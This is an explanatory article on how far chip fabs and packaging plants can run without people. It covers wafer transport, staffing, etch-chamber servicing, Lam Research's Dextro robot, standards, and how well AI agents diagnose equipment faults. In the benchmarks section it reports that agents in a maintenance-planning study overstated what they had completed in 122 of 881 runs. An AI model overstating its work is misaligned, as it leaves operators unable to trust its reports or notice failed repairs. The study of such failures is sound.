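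In IBM's fabs for 200-millimeter wafers, employees still identified lots by bar code and carried them from tool to tool, occasionally to the wrong one. The East Fishkill fab for 300-millimeter wafers, which opened in 2002, moved lots by monorail and scheduled them with software. IBM's Perry Hartswick told Automation World that it was the first fully automated line in the world, in which "the system makes the decisions about what product to run next". Customers' orders went straight into the schedule, and the software could add measurement steps when a process was running badly or skip them when it was running well.

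According to Spooner, the plant had two 12-hour shifts every day of the year, so people were on site at all hours, although Automation World reports that the line ran "even when unattended". Unless a tool failed, workers could touch a wafer only when it went into its box at the start and when it came out about a month later.

### Why wafers suit machines

A wafer is almost an ideal part for a robot to handle. It is rigid, it has the same diameter as every other wafer in the line, and it goes back into the same kind of box after each of several hundred steps. A car body or a phone changes shape at nearly every station, so each station needs its own gripper and fixture. Fabs also agreed early on common SEMI standards for how machines communicate, so one control program can run tools from different suppliers.

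Product variety limits unattended running in most factories but has little effect on it in chip plants. Infineon makes over 400 products at its Dresden site, and TSMC made 12,682 in 2025. Changing products usually requires a new recipe and, in the patterning steps, a new mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern), but no one has to rebuild a fixture.

A stopped tool rarely stops the whole fab, because other tools can often do the same step and wafers can wait in storage. But some steps have to follow each other within a set time, so a long repair can spoil the wafers in the queue.

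Fabs also have unusually strong reasons to keep people away from the product. People shed particles, which ruin chips, and they make mistakes with very expensive material. A full box at East Fishkill could hold up to $2 million worth of finished chips, although most boxes held far less. The plant processed 525 wafers a day and each took a month to finish, so about 16,000 were in the plant at once, an average of only three for each of its 5,000 to 6,000 boxes. Michael Passow, an engineering manager at IBM, told Spooner that full automation cost $100 million or more, a few percent of the plant's $2 billion to $3 billion cost. Preventing the loss of 50 full boxes would pay for the automation.

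### How automated leading fabs are in 2026

Companies seldom put a percentage on their automation. The City of Dresden's *Semiconductor technology 4.0* (2022) reports that Infineon had automated 92% of the processes in its 20-year-old fab there. The site had about 2,000 staff and over 200 robots, about 100 of which loaded and unloaded machines. Infineon calls its line for 200-millimeter wafers the world's most highly automated factory. As with Xiaomi's 81%, it is unclear what the 92% is a share of. If it is a share of process steps, a batch of wafers that goes through 500 steps would still need a person at 40 of them.

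TSMC gives no such figure for transport or dispatching in its 2025 annual report. It does say it is extending automated transport to connect separate fab areas and developing a system to restart transport faster after earthquakes.

Even highly automated fabs can have gaps in their automated transport. A fab manager job advertised on Built In Singapore covers both the automated transport system and contractors who move material by hand. Some older fabs have ceilings too low for overhead rails. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Christian Felkel of the robot maker Kuka sees mobile robots as the way to carry wafer boxes in these fabs.

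Samsung aims to fully automate its chip production by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*. In November 2024, a Korean working group was developing industry-wide standards for complete automation, according to Shim's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*. Two years later, Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron were reportedly still working on common charging standards for mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

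Mark da Silva, who leads SEMI's work on smart manufacturing, told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory that can operate in the dark "is not a realistic goal". He said a fully automated factory is better defined as one that "can run without intervention for a period of time", but did not specify how long.

### Packaging plants are catching up

Finished wafers go to a packaging plant, where machines saw them into chips, mount the chips on bases with electrical contacts, seal them and test them. SEMI's paper found that these plants had only just begun to adopt full automation, after years of carrying and tracking material by hand, which fabs had already stopped doing. Much of the work is in Southeast Asia, where companies originally relied on cheap labor.

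Packaging is also harder to automate. Won Lee of the packaging company Amkor told Semiconductor Engineering that the carrier changes form during the process. A sawn wafer sits on a frame, the mounted chips may travel in strips, and the finished ones go into trays, so each stage needs different handling equipment. Different customers may require different steps for the same product. Packaging companies also made little use of SEMI's communication standards in the past, so their control software could not easily run their machines.

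Some companies that lagged in automation have caught up considerably. The Taiwanese company ASE began investing in lights-out production in 2015 and had 25 lights-out factories by 2021, according to Semiconductor Engineering. It required new machines to follow the communication standards and built converters for the old ones. It also trained more than 600 automation engineers, about 24 per factory. It is unclear how long any of the factories can run without people.

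TSMC has adopted a method from chip fabs for its advanced packaging. It developed a new transport box that can hold several kinds of packaging carrier, so the overhead transport system can handle them all the same way. It is also extending its fab control software to its packaging plants.

### Who still works in a fab

TSMC publishes a breakdown of its staff by job type. The breakdown covers the whole company, so the "professionals" category includes researchers and office staff as well as the engineers who look after production.

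| TSMC employees | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

The number of technicians grew much more slowly than the rest of the workforce. Automation of routine floor work could explain this, but so could heavy hiring of researchers. TSMC's four largest fabs can process over 13 million wafers a year. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, that comes to just under four hours of technician time per wafer, or about 14 hours for the whole workforce. These figures are rough because the staff also run smaller fabs and packaging plants, and actual output may be below capacity.

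Technicians restart stopped tools and replace parts. Equipment engineers are responsible for keeping the tools working, and process engineers are responsible for what the tools do to the wafers. They investigate bad results, decide what to do with held lots, run experiments and approve new recipes. Facilities crews look after the water, gases, cooling and power, mostly outside the cleanroom. Robots have started to do some of the inspection rounds, as in a successful pilot by the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, but a person still has to fix any problems they find.

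Fabs also depend on workers who aren't on the chipmaker's payroll. Toolmakers send their own field engineers to install and repair their machines, and Wccftech reports that Samsung has needed such visits for equipment too sensitive to ship out of the fab. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) describes a platform through which Samsung now shares process data with its suppliers in real time. Suppliers can diagnose some faults remotely, which saves a trip but still takes an engineer's time. TSMC's count of 90,557 employees also excludes more than 1,800 outside security staff.

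Figures from two sites show that new fabs still need many people. Infineon has about 3,250 employees in Dresden, including product developers, and its new fab there will create 1,000 more jobs, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Infineon opens Dresden fab*. Micron is building a fab in Singapore for about $24 billion and expects to start production in the second half of 2028. The plant will use AI and advanced robotics but is still expected to create about 1,600 jobs, according to Pulse 2.0's *Micron’s Planned $24 Billion Singapore Wafer Fab Breaks Ground*.

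That is $15 million of investment for each job, so wages are a small part of the cost of a chip, and an owner has little financial reason to remove the last few hundred people unless they cause errors or delays. Strikes are another possible reason to remove them, and Wccftech links Samsung's plan to a recent dispute with its union. Without its staff, a fab would probably keep moving wafers for some hours, while stopped tools and held lots accumulated. Samsung has now set up an organization to develop robots for its fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the organization to start with the preventive maintenance of process tools, which still depends heavily on engineers.

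## Servicing chip-making machines

The insides of process tools vary widely, unlike wafers and their standard boxes. Each model has its own lid, bolts, seals and parts that wear out, and a person usually has to reach in to change them. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported in November 2026 that people in Samsung's fabs still maintained the tools, supplied parts and looked after the facilities.

Fabs do much of this servicing on a schedule, for example after several hundred wafers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*. Servicing a tool too rarely leads to unexpected breakdowns, while servicing it too often wastes production time. Unexpected equipment failures still take up 40% to 70% of fab managers' time, and unplanned downtime costs up to $1 million an hour, according to SEMI's account of a workshop it held in March 2026.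 *Rethinking Connectivity for Lights-out Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by the industrial connector maker HARTING, puts the loss from an hour offline at tens of thousands of dollars. The higher figure may be for a stoppage that holds up much of a fab, and the lower one for a single tool.

### Servicing an etch chamber, step by step

An etch chamber is a vacuum vessel in which a plasma, a gas of charged particles, removes material from a wafer. The plasma also erodes the parts around the wafer and leaves a polymer film on the walls, which can flake off and ruin chips. The edge ring, which surrounds the wafer and keeps the etching even out to the wafer's rim, is one of the parts that wear quickly. Many tools clean their walls with a plasma between wafers, which delays the need for someone to open the chamber but does not eliminate it.

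Before technicians open the chamber, the fab's software sends waiting lots to other tools and the hot parts cool. The tool then pumps out the process gas, fills the chamber with nitrogen and repeats the cycle several times. If each cycle leaves 1% of the gas behind, three cycles leave a millionth. Gas trapped in the polymer escapes more slowly, so the technicians still need protection when they lock off the power and gas lines, bring the chamber up to atmospheric pressure and raise the lid.

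Technicians then take out the edge ring and other worn parts, and scrape and wipe the polymer off the surfaces that stay in place. The new parts are often made of brittle silicon, quartz or ceramic, and come in sealed plastic bags. A technician has to unwrap each one without contaminating it, seat it and check its position, because an off-center ring makes the etching uneven around the edge of the wafer.

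The seal is usually a rubber O-ring in a groove, and a single hair or scratch can make it leak. The technician inspects the groove, lays the ring in without twisting it and closes the lid. The technician then tightens the bolts a little at a time, in a crosswise order, to keep the pressure on the seal even.

The pumps then restore the vacuum. To test for leaks, the tool shuts the valve to the pumps and records how fast the pressure rises:

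leak rate = chamber volume × pressure rise / time

If the pressure in a 50-liter chamber rises by 2 millitorr in two minutes, gas is entering at 50 millitorr-liters per minute. (A millitorr is about one 760,000th of atmospheric pressure.) Some of that gas may be water vapor from the chamber walls, which enters more slowly over time, while a leak continues at a steady rate. If there is a leak, a technician may have to search for it by spraying helium around the joints, then reopen the chamber and repeat much of the work.

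Finally, the chamber has to requalify for production. It first runs spare wafers to coat the walls again, because a freshly cleaned chamber etches differently from a used one. Then it processes test wafers, and measuring tools check them for particles, etching speed and evenness. The fab also has to confirm that the tool is back in its approved configuration because, as SEMI points out, a service visit can leave behind a new user account or an open network port.

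| Step | Who or what does it today |
|---|---|
| Cool and purge | The tool, once a technician starts the routine |
| Open the chamber | Technicians |
| Remove worn parts | Technicians; some newer tools can swap the edge ring themselves |
| Clean | Technicians; a robot for polymer on the side walls of some tools |
| Fit and align new parts | Technicians; a robot for some parts of some tools |
| Tighten the seal | Technicians; a robot for the bolts of some tools |
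| Pump down | The tool |
| Test for leaks | The tool; technicians find and fix any leak |
| Requalify | The tool and the fab's transport system; engineers judge doubtful results |

Tools that swap their own edge rings do it without opening the chamber. The arm that handles wafers also carries the old ring out through the wafer slot and brings in a new one. This avoids some manual work, but only for parts thin enough to fit through the slot.

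### Dextro

The robot in the table is Dextro, which the American toolmaker Lam Research introduced in December 2024. *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) describes it as a mobile cart with a robot arm. Staff guide the cart to a tool and dock it, then a technician or engineer operates the robot remotely. The arm is a standard model from Universal Robots that can reach 85 centimeters and carry 5 kilograms.

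Dextro has three jobs, for which it uses interchangeable attachments:

- It installs consumable parts and presses them into place, with more than twice the accuracy of a person, according to Lam Research.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum. Lam Research puts the error rate of this job at up to 5% when people do it. A badly tightened bolt can change the chamber's temperature and take the tool out of production.
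- It removes polymer from the side walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. People who do this by hand need heavy breathing equipment.

All these figures come from the manufacturer, and it is unclear what the 5% is a share of. If it were 5% of bolts and a lid had 20 of them, 64% of manual services would leave at least one bolt wrong, which seems too many for a working fab. The 5% may be a worst case, or a share of whole jobs. "Twice the accuracy" is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the manual error.

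Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* repeats a claim that Dextro works with "sub-micron precision". Universal Robots specifies that Dextro's arm returns to the same position to within about 30 microns. That is good enough for tightening bolts, but any finer precision has to come from the attachment or from parts that guide each other into place.

Accounts also differ on how much Dextro can do. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) lists removing stuck wafers and changing bags of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats wafers before patterning. But at launch Dextro supported only two families of Lam Research's etch tools, Flex G and Flex H, which don't use photoresist, so the three jobs are a better guide to what it did in practice.

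The robot still needs an operator, either to steer every movement or mostly to start stored routines and watch them. It spares people some of the dirtiest and most repetitive manual work, but someone still has to open the chamber, remove the old parts and bring the new ones. The arm cannot lift a heavy lid because its limit is 5 kilograms, including the attachment.

### How far Dextro has spread

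At the launch, Lam Research said that several advanced fabs around the world were using Dextro, and a Samsung vice president endorsed it. In mid-2025, Fierce Sensors' *Lam Research Wins Best of Sensors Award for Dextro™ Collaborative Robot* confirmed that Samsung's fabs were among those using it. The robot still worked only on the Flex G and H tools, although Lam Research planned to extend it to others.

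Lam Research has since told investors that demand is growing. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, from January 2026, reports "traction" for Dextro and an installed base of more than 100,000 chambers. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that the company expanded Dextro the following quarter, when its customer support business had record revenue of $2.1 billion. That business also sells spare parts and upgrades, so robots may have contributed very little to the record. According to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, management again described continued momentum in the call on the June quarter.

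Oitzman reports that one Dextro can serve up to 100 chambers that each need it once a month. By a rough calculation, covering all 100,000 of Lam Research's chambers at that rate would take at least 1,000 robots, plus attachments for every type of chamber. The robots would still do only a few of the jobs in each service.

Competing robots are mostly at the trial stage. *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, the abstract of a SEMICON Korea keynote by Youbean Kim of Myongji University, describes automated preventive maintenance across the industry as "confined to isolated pilot projects". This fits Lam Research's reports if fabs with Dextro use it on only a small share of their tools.

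### The daily workload for 100 chambers

Suppose a fab has 100 etch chambers that Dextro can service, and each needs servicing every 30 days. If the services are spread evenly, about 3.3 chambers come due each day, or one every 7.2 hours.

Oitzman quotes Russell Dover of Lam Research as saying that each job takes Dextro up to 30 minutes, including docking, and typically takes two to four times as long by hand. If every service includes all three jobs, they take 3 to 6 hours by hand and 1.5 hours with the robot. Suppose also that a complete manual service takes 8 hours of technicians' work and keeps the chamber out of production for 12 hours, though actual times vary a lot between tools.

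| | By hand | With Dextro |
|---|---|---|
| Technician hours per service | 8 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| Technician hours per day, 100 chambers | 27 | 12 to 22 |
| Chambers out for service at any moment, on average | 1.7 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Services per day that need a person | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Counting its operator's time, Dextro saves between about a fifth and a little over half of the work. It also reduces the time chambers are offline by 150 to 450 chamber-hours a month. That is at most 0.6% of total chamber-hours, but it could be worth a lot where each hour offline costs tens of thousands of dollars. The robot would be busy for 150 hours a month, about a fifth of the time, so the limit of 100 chambers per robot probably allows for moving it around the fab and for services that fall due together.

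The last row of the table matters most for running without people. Dextro makes each service shorter, but a person still has to come just as often.

If all the technicians left, another 3.3 chambers would miss a scheduled service each day. Half the fab's chambers would be overdue after 15 days and all of them after 30. Some could keep running past the due date, with more particles and lower yields. But breakdowns would probably stop the fab before missed services did. Weidman reports 250 hours between failures for a metal deposition tool. At that rate, 100 machines would at first have nearly ten failures a day. After ten days without repairs, only about 38% of them would still be running, even if every scheduled service had been done.

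### Lithography machines

Lithography scanners, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, are harder to service and harder to do without. One costs $300 million, according to Price. A fab has far fewer scanners than etch chambers, so when a scanner stops, the others may have little spare capacity to take over its work.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and a large curved mirror called the collector gathers the light. Some of the tin lands on the collector. Hydrogen gas removes much of it, but the mirror gradually reflects less light and eventually needs replacing. The device that produces the droplets also wears out. Replacing these parts means opening a crowded vacuum system, moving heavy, delicate modules with lifting equipment,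 and realigning everything.

Software does many of the measurements and adjustments afterwards. ASML's field engineers, many of whom work permanently at customers' fabs, do much of the physical work. The chipmaker's staff take on more of the routine servicing as they gain experience, and specialists at headquarters can help remotely with difficult faults. None of Dextro's three jobs involves a scanner.

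Other toolmakers keep service staff near their customers. 김 (2026), in *반도체 장비 '빅4' 용인행…원삼에 기술지원 전진기지*, reports that Applied Materials will build a support center for operating and maintaining its tools at the new chip cluster in Yongin, South Korea. The company would have less reason to build the center if it expected robots to take over this work within a few years, although the center could later house remote operators.

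### The eight-year forecast

In 2025, SEMI asked 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix how long it would take to automate preventive maintenance. About half expected it to take ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*.

This number is a forecast. Asia Business Daily's account of the white paper, which SEMI published in 2026 with two Korean industry groups, indicates that respondents were estimating how long automation would take. SEMICON Korea also describes the number as the time the industry expects to need to fully automate preventive maintenance. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, instead describes an average gap of more than eight years between "recognition and actual deployment", which sounds like a measured delay. Counted from the summer of 2025, the average forecast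 falls in late 2033.

An average of 79 guesses is not precise enough to justify the decimals. If about half the respondents said ten years, the others averaged roughly six and a half. If ten years was also the longest answer the form allowed, respondents actually expected a longer time, on average, than the reported figure.

The sample was probably biased too. Shim (2025), in *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*, invited chipmakers, equipment suppliers, integrators and solution providers worldwide to take part, so people interested in automation may have been more likely to answer. SEMI Korea led the survey. According to SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing Initiative*, a Korean working group wrote the white paper, using the survey, interviews and a review of technical trends.

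Respondents agreed more on the obstacles. According to SEMICON Korea, 87.3% named "equipment not designed for automation". That matches 69 of the 79 respondents.

Shim also reports that more than 97% of component logistics are not designed for robots. The figure could refer to parts, packages or deliveries. It also matches 77 of the 79 respondents, so it may instead measure their opinions. According to Asia Business Daily, most chip plants still pack and carry spare parts by hand, and automating this would require standard packaging, labels and identification data. Even if a robot could fit an edge ring, a person would still have to find the right one, deliver it and take it out of its bag.

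### Standards or dexterity?

A SEMI white paper concludes that the remaining obstacle to autonomous fabs is a lack of interoperability, not of technology. It lists eight areas that need standards. The first is robot-ready equipment, meaning machines designed so a robot can reach, grip, remove and replace their parts. The others include common robot interfaces, modular tools, shared data formats and packaging that robots can handle.

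Standards would certainly help. If every lid had the same bolts, with clear space above them and pins to guide the lid into place, one robot could service tools from many suppliers. Developers now have to solve the same problem again for each tool model. In Semiconductor Engineering's article on robots in fabs, Adrien Plouffe of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries calls "cross-system integration" the biggest challenge, because mobile robots don't easily exchange commands with industrial systems. Christian Felkel of Kuka adds that few integrators understand both mobile robots and chipmaking.

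A machine's design greatly affects how easy it is to service. HARTING describes a subsystem with nearly 100 hardwired connections that took weeks to build, and finding a fault in it put the system out of action for several days. Plugs that fit in only one position would make such a system easier for both people and robots to service. HARTING sells these plugs, but another company's would also work.

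Yet two examples from the industry suggest that standards are not enough. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, told a trade conference that putting an O-ring into a tool or driving a screw was "still a significant challenge" for robot hands. HARTING expects that finding and changing a thermocouple, a small temperature sensor on thin wires, will still need a person's dexterity and judgment.

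Warner was speaking around 2024, and Dextro already tightens bolts. It can because it works on a known tool with an attachment made for the job, which supports SEMI's view. The O-ring and the thermocouple are harder because they bend. A designer could put the O-ring in a rigid cartridge or the thermocouple in a plug-in module, but the new part would also have to survive the plasma, hold a vacuum and shed no particles. Developing it would be a technical problem even if an industry standard described it.

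Lam Research's experience is a useful test of SEMI's claim. The company makes both the etch tool and the robot, so it can fit them to each other without a rival's cooperation. If a lack of shared standards were the only obstacle, Lam should have been able to automate a complete service of its own chambers. Instead, the robot it has put into production does three jobs and has a human operator. Reasons unrelated to shared standards might explain part of this, such as a lack of demand or the age of the chambers, which people designed for human hands.

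New standards would also take a long time to reach existing fabs. Process tools can stay in use for many years, and Lam Research alone has more than 100,000 chambers in the field. Fabs will have to replace or rebuild these tools, or use robots skilled enough to service them as they are.

Unplanned work is even harder to automate, because no standard can specify where a broken part will be. Price describes stuck wafers that someone has to salvage, and small oil leaks that can cause millions of dollars of damage if no one catches them early. SEMI is probably right that a lack of standards is the main obstacle to automating the repetitive steps on new tools, but for old tools and unexpected problems, the robots' skill matters at least as much.

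### Samsung's 2028 plan

Samsung has a more ambitious schedule than the average respondent in SEMI's survey. ETNews reports that its new robotics team, under vice president Lee Seok-won, plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start putting robots into fabs in 2028. Several South Korean robot makers are preparing to bid. The first robots would arrive only two years before Samsung's 2030 deadline for fully automating its chip production, and about five years before the survey's average date.

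Samsung has also begun talks with its main equipment suppliers about AI that detects tool faults early and reduces human intervention, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 반도체 협력사에 “AI로 장비 고장·오류 사전 대응” 주문...장비업계 기술 전략 바뀌나*. The suppliers reportedly include Lam Research, ASML and the three other largest toolmakers. Fewer unexpected failures would also make the robots' work more predictable.

Work on standards is at an early stage, as the talks between Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on charging mobile robots show. According to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron* (2026), the talks cover batteries, connectors, charging stations and communications, and SEMI is taking part. In November 2026 the group had no approved specification or schedule and had not decided which components a standard should include. Charging is also one of the easier things to standardize, because no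 one has to redesign a process tool.

A robot that enters a fab in 2028 could do anything from carrying spare parts to servicing a whole chamber. To judge Samsung's progress, an outsider would need to know how many of the nine steps the robots complete, on how many makes of tool, and how many hours their operators work. The clearest sign of success would be a chamber that goes through full services and returns to production, month after month, without a person touching it or steering the robot.

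## Finding faults and deciding what to repair

A robot that could replace every part of an etch chamber would still need a way to determine which part to replace and when. This depends more on data and reasoning than on physical skill, so AI could take over much of it before robots can do the repairs. The work has four steps: detect a fault, locate its cause, choose a repair, and check that the repair worked.

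Suppose a vacuum chamber starts to take longer than usual to pump down. The cause could be a leaking lid seal (50% likely, 6 hours to check), a sticking valve (30%, 1 hour) or a faulty pressure gauge (20%, half an hour). If a technician checks the seal first because it is the most likely cause, then the valve and the gauge, finding the fault takes 6.6 hours on average. Checking the gauge, then the valve, then the seal takes 4.3 hours. The fastest approach on average is to start with the check that has the best chance of finding the fault per hour of work, so a diagnostician needs to know how long each check takes as well as how likely each fault is.

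The choice of repair depends on practical matters such as whether spare parts are available. According to McKinsey's *Need to boost semiconductor fab efficiency?*, a missing part can make an outage up to six times as long. Checking the repair can also take longer than expected. If a chamber used to develop a fault about once every 100 hours, there is a 37% chance that it will run for 100 hours without the fault even if the repair did nothing. The test has to run for 300 hours to reduce that chance to 5%.

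### Detecting and predicting failures

Anomaly detection compares current readings with a record of healthy operation and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more healthy machines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Adopting Predictive Maintenance On Fab Tools* describes how engineers at the toolmaker PSK recorded more than 500 runs of a machine that strips photoresist. They learned to detect vacuum leaks from the angle of a pressure-control valve while the machine kept working. The usual leak test takes the machine out of production.

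This method mostly needs data from healthy machines, which plants have plenty of. But it only shows that something is unusual, not what has failed or how long the machine will last.

A remaining-life estimate is a forecast of how long a part can run before it needs replacing. In a plating tool, for example, the electrical resistance of a contact ring rises as chemicals coat it. If the resistance has gone from 10 to 20 milliohms in 20 days and the ring needs replacing at 30, a straight-line projection gives it another 20 days. Wear often speeds up, though, so better methods use data from machines that have already failed to model how it usually progresses.

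Such methods need readings that continue up to the failure and a record of what broke. Such data is scarce, partly because a well-run plant replaces parts before they fail. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked at 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or similar context. Companies have more data of their own, but it may be incomplete. Lam Research's etch and deposition tools have over 2,000 sensors, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Yet around 2022 Boyd Finlay, an engineer at GlobalFoundries, said his company was "not ready" for predictive maintenance because it lacked suitable data from many critical components, including pumps and chillers outside the main tool.

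Published accuracy figures can also be misleading. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, had an AI agent rebuild three methods with reported accuracies of 99.7–99.9% at diagnosing bearing faults. The rebuilt versions scored 58–67% on bearings that were not in the training data. Some of the gap may come from the team dividing the data differently, since they could not obtain the original division.

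Even an accurate prediction of a failure may come too late to help. McKinsey's *Predictive maintenance the wrong solution to the right problem in chemicals* points out that two weeks' warning is useful for a truck or a machine tool, but less so for a chemical plant that needs months to plan a shutdown and get the parts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 10 of a plant's 1,000 machines will fail this week. A monitor that catches 90% of coming failures flags nine of them. If it also flags 5% of the healthy machines, it produces 49.5 false alarms on average, so only 9 of its 58.5 alarms, or about 15%, are real. In general:

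share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of machines about to fail, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of healthy machines that it flags. Catching every failure would raise the 15% only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% would raise it to 50%.

The same monitor does worse on more reliable machines, because it has fewer real failures to find.

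| Average time between failures | Machines that fail within a week | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 49% | 95% |
| 16,700 hours | 1% | 15% |
| 72,000 hours | 0.2% | 4% |

The top row uses Weidman's specification for a metal deposition tool. The bottom row uses the reliability each machine would need for a line of 100 to average 30 days between stops. Long unattended running therefore requires machines so reliable that nearly all of this monitor's alarms would be false.

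False alarms waste technicians' time and lost production if each one leads someone to open a machine. Suppose the 1,000 machines are etch chambers, and each opening takes 8 hours of technicians' work and stops production for 12 hours, as in the previous section's example. The alarms would then take 468 hours of work a week, about 12 full-time jobs, and 702 chamber-hours of production. About 85% of both would go to chambers with no fault.

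If an unexpected failure stops a chamber for 48 hours, a fab with ten failures a week loses 480 chamber-hours without the monitor. With the monitor, it loses 750 to openings and the one missed failure, so it would do better to switch the monitor off. The monitor is worth running only if a failure costs at least 6.5 times as much as an opening. Some failures cost that much because they contaminate the chamber or ruin expensive wafers. McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* nevertheless finds that false positives cancel out the savings from predictive maintenance "in too many cases".

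Patrick Pannese of the software company PDF Solutions gave Semiconductor Engineering a much higher estimate, saying that taking a tool down for service costs around $21 million. That is 7,200 wafers, a day's work for the tool, multiplied by $3,000 each. But a stop mostly delays wafers instead of destroying them, and other tools may process some of them, so the real cost is usually far lower.

The monitor also raises the number of interventions from 10 a week to about 60, though managers can schedule many of them for the day shift. Opening a machine can damage it. If 2% of openings left a new fault, such as a hair on a seal, the unnecessary ones would cause about one extra failure a week.

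A cheap second test can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the monitor and made unrelated mistakes, about 77% of the alarms it confirmed would be real. Two programs that read the same sensor will often make the same mistakes, so the second test should use different evidence. One option is a wafer-shaped wireless sensor that the tool's own robot can carry through the machine. In a case reported by Nordson, which makes these sensors, stray particles had cut a tool's output by half for about ten days, and the sensor identified the problem in about ten minutes.

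### How well AI agents diagnose machines

AI agents, language models that can use tools and run code, are already good at building monitoring software. Chen and colleagues gave agents two hours and data from some machines, then tested the agents' programs on machines or operating conditions they had not seen. Across 24 datasets, including ones on bearings, batteries, engines and oil wells, the programs built by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 43% less error on average than a simple baseline. Standard automated machine-learning tools reduced the error by less than 20%, and only 6 of 30 implementations of published methods beat Astra's own design.

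But Astra's programs did worse than the baseline in 5 of 58 runs, and some of the successes were misleading. In a dataset on building ventilation, faults occurred on the same schedule in every unit, so most of the leading agents learned to predict them from the time. When the researchers shifted the clocks, scores of up to 86% fell to about 18% or less.

Finding the cause of a fault from raw signals was much harder for the models of early 2026. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested how well six models could identify faults and recommend repairs or better settings using sensor data from robot arms. The best, GPT-5.1, scored 21.5%. It did fairly well on collisions, which cause a sudden force, but scored zero on missing screws. It also correctly identified only 14% of healthy runs, which would make its alarms almost useless. On simpler questions about reading the signals, a human expert scored 96–98%,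 compared with 66–71% for the best model. The repair scores partly reflect familiarity with the manufacturer's manual. Newer models may do considerably better.

In *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of 99 tasks with access to specialist programs and 25% without. The tasks included estimating an engine's remaining life, classifying faults and comparing maintenance costs. Most failures came from using the right programs in the wrong order. The 80.8% may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers derived some of the correct answers from the same algorithms that the programs use. In a separate test of transfer from bearings to motors, completion fell from 84.1% to 42.7%.

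Adding an agent to a good diagnostic tool can also make the results worse. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on faults in a simulated chemical plant. The models averaged 64.7% on their own and 77.4% when they saw the answer of a simple statistical classifier, but the classifier alone scored 83.3%. The models would have scored 92.8% if they had always known whether to trust their own answer or the classifier's.

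In 295 cases the classifier was right and the model's first answer was wrong. The model still answered wrongly in 140 of them (47%). Telling the models to weigh both sources did not help, and also reminding them of their own earlier diagnosis raised the share of missed corrections to 73%. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) similarly warns that a plausible first diagnosis can anchor a model's later reasoning. In a small test on real data from a chip etching tool, incorrect advice overturned 6 of 23 correct judgments.

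For maintenance planning, Patel and colleagues tested older models on 141 tasks involving cooling and ventilation equipment. The best model initially completed 65%. In 881 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. This is especially serious in an unattended plant, where nobody may notice that a repair didn't work. Results also varied widely between kinds of equipment. In extra tests, agents completed 26.7% of tasks on a metro train's compressor but nearly all of those on a company's own maintenance records.

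### Why software results carry over only partly

Redwood Research reported that by 2026, AI could often complete very large software tasks when the results were easy to check. That ability applies directly to building fault-monitoring software and to searching manuals and maintenance records. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a system that combines a chipmaking tool's alarms and process readings with the five most similar past cases, then ranks the possible causes of a chip defect.

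Evidence is harder for an agent to gather when diagnosing physical equipment than when debugging software. A programmer can copy a faulty program, reproduce the error, try a fix, run the tests and undo the change, often within minutes. Inspecting the inside of an etch chamber may take half a day and can destroy evidence, since lifting the lid breaks the vacuum and may disturb the seal that was leaking.

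The benchmarks leave most of this out because they give the agent recorded data or simulated equipment. Chen and colleagues cite one test, by McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in which agents diagnose a simulated appliance step by step. A good score indicates that an agent can reason about evidence once somebody has collected it, but not that it would know which panel to open or notice that a bolt felt loose. A technician with a camera could provide that information, but the plant would still need a person for each diagnosis.

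### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In a debate with Cotra, Lee argues that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because the missing workers knew things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. If so, AI systems that had read every textbook would face the same difficulty.

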